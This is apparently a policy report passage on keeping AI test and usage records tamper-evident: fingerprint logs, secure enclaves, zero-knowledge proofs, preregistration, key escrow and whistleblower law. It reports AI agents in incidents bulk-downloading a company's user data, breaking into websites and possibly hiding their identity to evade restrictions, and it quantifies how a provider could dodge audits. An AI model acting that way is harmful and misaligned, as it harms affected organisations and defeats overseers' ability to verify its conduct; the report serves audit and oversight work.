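That was a missed opportunity, because privacy is a weak reason to delete evaluation data. Most test questions come from researchers or from other models, so the transcripts contain little about real people. Storage is also cheap. If Anthropic's 481 million transcripts averaged one megabyte each, they would take up 481 terabytes and cost about $10,000 a month to store, at $20 per terabyte.

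The retention period for these logs has to allow for slow discovery. OpenAI may have taken as long as 54 days to document the Medicare breach, and Anthropic took more than six months to find its January incident. A company that deleted such logs after 30 days could have lost the evidence of both. Even six months would have been too short for Anthropic's incident, so keeping logs for several years would be safer.

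Transcripts of real break-ins are an exception to the point about privacy. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company. The company would presumably want every copy erased, but an investigator would want to know what the model took. A provider could remove the stolen data and keep the record of each action, but an outsider should check the original first because the provider might remove too much.

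The conflict is harder to resolve for deployment data, where the records are people's private conversations. Keeping them all for years would be intrusive and would attract thieves. One compromise would be to keep a small random sample, chosen as the conversations take place, so that neither the user nor the provider could change it by deleting conversations later. Suppose a model handles 100 million conversations a day and the provider keeps one in 10,000. If a serious failure occurs once in a million conversations, the sample has a 97% chance of including at least one example within a year, and the provider can still delete the other 99.99% of conversations on schedule.

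Some users would object to having even one conversation in 10,000 kept against their wishes, and in Europe such a scheme would probably need a law to authorize it. It would also rely on the provider to draw the sample honestly.

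## Ways to keep evidence outside the provider's control

A provider that holds the only copy of a record can edit or delete it without anyone else knowing. It can no longer do so once someone outside the company has an independent record, which can be a full copy or just a cryptographic fingerprint. Making a fingerprint takes almost no computing, while a mathematical proof of what a model did can take dozens of times as much computing as producing the model's answer.

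### Fingerprints and append-only logs

A provider can commit to a file without revealing it by depositing the file's cryptographic hash with an outsider. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string or construct a second file that matches it.

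1. When a test run or conversation ends, the provider's software adds a random number to the record and computes the fingerprint.
2. It immediately sends the fingerprint to a log run by an outside body. The log adds the time and computes each entry partly from the one before, so nobody can later remove or insert an entry without changing all those after it.
3. An auditor later picks an entry, asks the provider for the record and its random number, recomputes the fingerprint and compares the two.

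The random number prevents guessing. Without it, anyone could compute the fingerprints of "pass" and "fail" and see which one the provider had deposited.

A match proves that the record hasn't changed since the deposit. If the fingerprints differ, or the provider can't produce the record, the auditor knows that something is wrong but can't recover the original.

Commitments take little computation and storage. The provider can combine a day's fingerprints by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one remains. For 100 million conversations this takes 27 rounds, and the provider can later prove that a given conversation was included by supplying 27 fingerprints, which total less than a kilobyte. The registry that Shen and colleagues built for AI agents' skills can also store only a fingerprint, and loading a skill through it took an average of 52 to 158 milliseconds,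 depending on the type of registry.

If the provider later altered 1% of its committed records, an auditor making 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one altered record, whether the log held 100,000 entries or 100 million. But a provider that wanted to hide one embarrassing transcript would alter only that one. In a log of a million records, 300 checks would have a 0.03% chance of finding it.

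A computer can recompute fingerprints quickly enough to check every record. At one gigabyte per second, a single processor would need less than six days to check the estimated 481 terabytes of transcripts that Anthropic searched. The auditor needs to sample records only when a person has to read them, or when the provider won't give the auditor's software access to all of them.

The auditor must choose the sample, and only after the provider has deposited the fingerprints. If the provider could choose the sample, it could keep rebuilding the log until the sample missed the altered records. Each attempt would have a 5% chance of success, so the chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts would be 63%.

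Fingerprints would be useful in Illinois, where the General Assembly let developers protect secrets by stopping auditors from copying or keeping documents. A fingerprint reveals no secrets, so a developer would have trouble justifying a ban on taking one. An auditor who read 300 misuse alerts could leave with a single fingerprint of the whole set. If the developer produced 300 alerts the following year, anyone could use the fingerprint to check whether they were the same ones.

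None of these checks can find a record that the provider never committed. If the provider discards the fifth run of a test before computing its fingerprint, the log will still pass every check. A provider that deposits fingerprints once a week also has up to a week to edit its records before each deposit.

### Attested execution

An auditor may also doubt that a record was accurate when it was made. In attested execution, secure hardware runs a test in a sealed-off part of a computer, called an enclave, and signs a statement of what it ran. If the hardware works as advertised, the computer's owner can't see into the enclave or change what happens there.

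Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an AI audit around this idea:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and the software that will score the answers.
2. An enclave starts a publicly known program and signs a statement identifying it, using a key that the hardware's maker controls.
3. The provider and the auditor check the statement. The provider then sends in its model and the auditor sends in its test, both encrypted, so neither sees the other's material.
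4. The enclave runs the test and publishes the overall result, with a signed statement containing the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the scoring software.
5. When customers later use the product, another enclave checks that the model has the same fingerprint and signs each answer.

The final step would catch a provider that substituted a cheaper model after the audit.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran Llama 3.1, a small open model with eight billion parameters, on Amazon's enclaves. Because these used ordinary processors, the model produced only 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU) without an enclave. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 48 times the $0.12 on the GPU. (The paper's abstract gives 21.7 times, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave.) A test that produced 500,000 tokens would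 cost only $29 but take about three days.

They expected GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. But in 2025 they noted that such enclaves could not yet span several GPUs, and the largest models don't fit on one.

Fitting the model in the enclave also required compressing it. The compressed model answered 51.4% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model, although the two setups differed in how much text the model could handle at once. An audit of a compressed model could therefore understate what the real product can do, which is a serious problem if the audit is testing for dangerous abilities.

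Ghanem and Al-Bander give attested execution their highest grade for evidence. An outside log of fingerprints protects records from tampering once they are deposited, while attested execution also makes them hard to fabricate before then. Ghanem and Al-Bander would extend attested execution from tests to the actions AI agents take with software tools, which would help with incidents like those of 2026.

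The main objection is that everyone has to trust the maker of the hardware. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation depends on the maker's keys and firmware, and works only on certain chips, excluding Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Researchers have also broken several kinds of enclave. The maker may also have a conflict of interest, because Google designs its own AI chips and Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic.

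Running the audit on hardware from several makers would help, because a cheat would have to compromise every maker's hardware to fake every result. But Schnabl and colleagues note that this makes secrets less safe, since a thief needs to break only one enclave to steal the model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in a chip maker. The provider first commits to its model. For a given question and answer, it then produces a file that lets anyone verify that the committed model gave that answer, without revealing the model.

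A language model mostly multiplies and adds numbers, so the provider can write the model's computation as a very long list of equations. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) puts the number at over a billion even for a model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Checking the equations one by one would be as slow as running the model, so the provider encodes them as polynomials, and the verifier tests these at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d are equal at no more than d points. If the provider's polynomial is wrong and has degree 3, a verifier who picks a random point from 2¹²⁴ possibilities has at most a 3 in 2¹²⁴ chance of missing the error. By checking very little of the computation, the verifier can therefore be almost certain that all of it is correct. The provider also mixes in random numbers so that the checks reveal nothing about the model.

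Proofs are quick to verify but slow to generate. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes how zkLLM, a 2024 system, first handled models with up to 13 billion parameters, taking up to 15 minutes per answer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 341 times as long as running the model itself, which had 7 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a much longer time, possibly because of differences in hardware and text length.

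Newer systems are much better. On a single GPU, Solberg's system, Sable, takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve works on a model with 401 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them active for any one token. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed a system specifically for audits, but they calculated its times by adding separate benchmarks of each operation on synthetic data.

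| System | Model size (parameters) | Time to produce the proof | Hides the model? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 7 billion | 34 seconds for 1,024 tokens | Yes | *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 7 billion | 388 seconds | Yes | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| zkLLMPoT, October 2026 | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens (estimate) | Yes, by design | Liang and colleagues |
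| Sable, November 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No | Solberg |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | 401 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes | Solberg |

At Sable's rate of 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens, proving 1,000 test answers of that length would take one GPU about 26 hours and cost $64, which is trivial next to the price of an audit. Proving every answer for a service with 100 million conversations a day would cost $6.4 million a day, so a provider could prove only a sample, such as one conversation in 10,000 for $640 a day. These figures are for a 32-billion-parameter model, and proving a frontier model's answers would cost more.

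The zkLLMPoT protocol prevents a provider from training the tested model on the auditor's questions. The provider commits to the model before the auditor chooses the questions, then proves what score the model gets on them. The auditor learns the score and nothing else about the weights. But the proof doesn't show that customers use the same model, so the provider would also have to produce proofs for some ordinary conversations.

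### What the proofs leave open

Sable's proofs are exact but leak information. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal a model's weights, so they suit open models, whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token of the answer. It also doesn't check how tokens are randomly sampled, and a proof still passes if the provider cuts the answer short.

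Commercial models use rounded decimal arithmetic, and the results can vary slightly with the hardware and the number of simultaneous users. Sable and FlashProve instead prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In Solberg's test on a 32-billion-parameter model, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token only 86% of the time. A proof about the whole-number version is therefore weak evidence about a product that runs the decimal version.

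Solberg proposes selling the whole-number version. It ran as fast as a common compressed version for a single user, and at 79% of that version's speed for 32 users at once. Song would instead leave the product unchanged and check random pieces of its actual computation, allowing for rounding. This tolerates more cheating, since by default just under half of the computation can be wrong without detection. Lowering that limit to a tenth raises the number of pieces to check from 315 to 2,073, which takes about 6.6 times as much work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also proves only a sample of the computation, layer by layer, and reports one trial of this on a 70-billion-parameter model.

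Most audits can use a simpler method than zero-knowledge proofs. An auditor who can use the model on the provider's premises can rerun some of the logged questions and compare the new answers with the logged ones. With the same type of chip, software and settings, the answers can match bit for bit. Rerunning a question takes no more computation than answering it the first time. Zero-knowledge proofs are more valuable for people to whom the provider would never give this access, such as the public or a foreign government.

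Even a perfect proof gives no information about other runs. A provider could test 50 versions of a model, obtain a valid proof for each, and publish only the best result.

### Registering tests in advance

Registration addresses unreported test runs. Before a test, the provider tells an outside registry which model version it will test, which questions it will use, how many runs it will do and what score counts as a pass. The registry publishes these details as a numbered entry, so anyone can later check whether the provider reported a result. Filing takes a few minutes of staff time.

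Medical researchers have for decades registered trials, declaring in advance what they will measure. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large US government-funded trials of drugs and dietary supplements for treating or preventing cardiovascular disease. The share reporting a significant benefit fell from 57% before 2000, when researchers began to register such trials, to 8% afterward. Other things changed too, but registration makes it harder for researchers to pick whichever outcome looks best.

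Registration has not guaranteed publication, however. US law requires many clinical trials to report results within a year of completion, but DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that only 41% did so. An AI registry would need someone to follow up on missing results and impose penalties.

A test registry would also need a way to notice unregistered tests, which attested execution could provide. If an auditor encrypts its questions so that only an enclave can read them, the provider can't run that test anywhere else. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave also publishes a statement when it starts, so a run that never reported a result should still leave a trace. The provider could still write similar questions and practice on them privately.

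### Escrow of sealed data

A fingerprint can identify a record but can't restore it if it is lost. To preserve the record, the provider can deposit an encrypted copy with a third party, to be opened only under agreed conditions, such as a court order or a serious incident.

Neither the provider nor the escrow company should hold the only key. A standard solution is to split the key among three holders, such as a regulator, a court and the provider, so that any two can rebuild it. If the key is the number 7, for example, the provider picks a line that passes through 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 4x, and gives each holder one of the points (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one point reveals nothing about the key.

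The escrow company can't see what it is storing, so a provider could deposit meaningless data. An auditor can check for this by occasionally opening a random sample of files. If 1% of the files are junk, opening 300 has about a 95% chance of exposing at least one. Opening files is more intrusive than checking fingerprints, so an auditor would probably do this with test transcripts and avoid private conversations.

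### Records that others already hold

Business customers often keep their own logs of prompts and responses. An auditor can choose conversations from these logs and ask the provider for its copies. This tests whether the provider's records are complete, because the sample comes from outside them. If the provider has dropped 1% of its records without knowing which customers will help the auditor, 300 such requests will find at least one missing record with about 95% probability.

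Providers could make this easier by sending a signed receipt with each answer. Song dismisses receipts because they are statements by the provider, the party that customers want to catch cheating. That objection holds when the question is whether the answer came from the advertised model. But a receipt for a conversation missing from the provider's log proves that the log is incomplete, and the provider can't deny its own signature.

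Customers have no records of a provider's internal tests, where several of the incidents of 2026 began. A cloud company that rents computers to the provider has some evidence, since it knows how many chip-hours it billed. If the provider can account for only 9 million of 10 million chip-hours, an auditor should ask what the rest were for, which could expose a secret training run. But this check would miss a discarded safety test, which might use 100 chip-hours, or 0.001% of the total. Providers that own their data centers may have no such outside record.

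Organizations affected by an AI agent may have server logs showing what it did to them, as the German wiki did, but they often can't tell whose agent it was. Providers could fix this by having their agents sign requests to websites, though an agent trying to get around restrictions might not sign them.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about a test that left no record at all. If five people know about a discarded run and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, there is a 41% chance that somebody will. If fear of dismissal reduces each person's chance to 2%, the total drops to 10%. (In practice colleagues influence each other, so the chances aren't independent.)

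The whistleblower protections in Illinois and California have almost the same wording and cover almost the same people. Both bar a developer from punishing safety staff who tell the authorities or the right people inside the company about a violation or a substantial danger, and from using a contract to prevent such reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. They must also share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except for any officer or director accused in the report.

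The two states differ more on enforcement. Under California's SB 53, an employee can sue and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. The Illinois General Assembly left retaliation off the list of violations that carry a civil penalty and gave employees no right to sue under the Act, so they would have to use the state's older Whistleblower Act.

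The Illinois Act also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts employees' reports from public-records requests, but cites Section 30, which is unrelated to those reports, instead of Section 20, which contains the whistleblower rules. A court would probably read the exemption as intended, but an engineer deciding whether to come forward might not want to rely on that.

Neither law specifically protects an employee who goes to a journalist, as OpenAI staff did over the German wiki. Contractors aren't covered either.

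A whistleblower's report is most useful when an auditor can check it. An employee who remembers a date and a run number can give the auditor something to look for in the fingerprint log or the computing records without taking any confidential files.

### Unchanged records can still mislead

All the technical methods can prove more about a record's history than about its content. Ghanem and Al-Bander put this as "integrity is not coverage", and give the example of a company that fingerprinted pages at 3,413 web addresses. At 74 of them, its software stopped reading at a limit of about eight megabytes, so those fingerprints were correct but covered only the part of each page that the software had read.

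An AI agent's log can easily be authentic but incomplete. If the logging system saves only the first 100 actions of each run and the agent breaks into a website on its 140th, the log won't show the break-in. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to include a statement of whether the observation finished, what population the record came from, and what was left out and why. The provider would usually write this statement, so an auditor would have to test it.

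The table compares how the methods would deal with a bad test result.

| Method | The provider edits the result later | The provider invents the result from the start | The provider never reports the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint deposited immediately | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Attested execution | Caught | Caught | Missed, unless the test runs only in an enclave |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Caught | Caught | Missed |
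| Advance registration | Missed | Missed | Caught, if the provider registered the run |
| Escrow | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Whistleblower | Possibly caught | Possibly caught | Possibly caught |

Registration and fingerprints are worth using together because they address different failures and both take little effort. With both in place, rerunning a sample of the recorded tests would catch many invented results.

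### Privacy and theft

Providers can object that keeping evidence elsewhere breaks their promises to users, but this objection is weak for fingerprints. If a user deletes a conversation, the provider can delete both the text and the random number, and then nobody can recover what the user wrote from the fingerprint. The fingerprint still shows that a conversation existed, and a European regulator might treat even that as personal data.

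Escrow of real conversations is harder to defend. Encryption helps, because the key holders can destroy the key for a batch of conversations when its retention period ends, which makes every copy unreadable. But users would have to trust the key holders not to open the data for other purposes, and governments may be tempted to widen the conditions for opening it. Providers could reduce this risk by escrowing all their test transcripts but only a small sample of real conversations.

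Extra copies also raise the risk of theft, but splitting the key makes this much less serious. If each of three key holders has a 1% chance of theft in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that thieves get two parts of the key is about 0.03%. They would also have to steal the encrypted data.

### What providers have used so far

The simplest and most common independent record is the set of transcripts an outside evaluator keeps when it runs its own test, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Claude Mythos 5. METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, used transcripts that Anthropic supplied.

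The more advanced methods are known to have been used only in experiments. Anthropic demonstrated FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, rather than its own model, Claude. Its earlier PySyft trial with the UK institute involved only small systems. It is unclear whether any provider has used advance registration or escrow in an audit.

Providers can start depositing fingerprints of their records before the harder methods are ready. Starting early matters because a fingerprint deposited in 2028 can't show whether someone edited the record in 2027. The companies that signed the White House accord could begin before their first auditors arrive.
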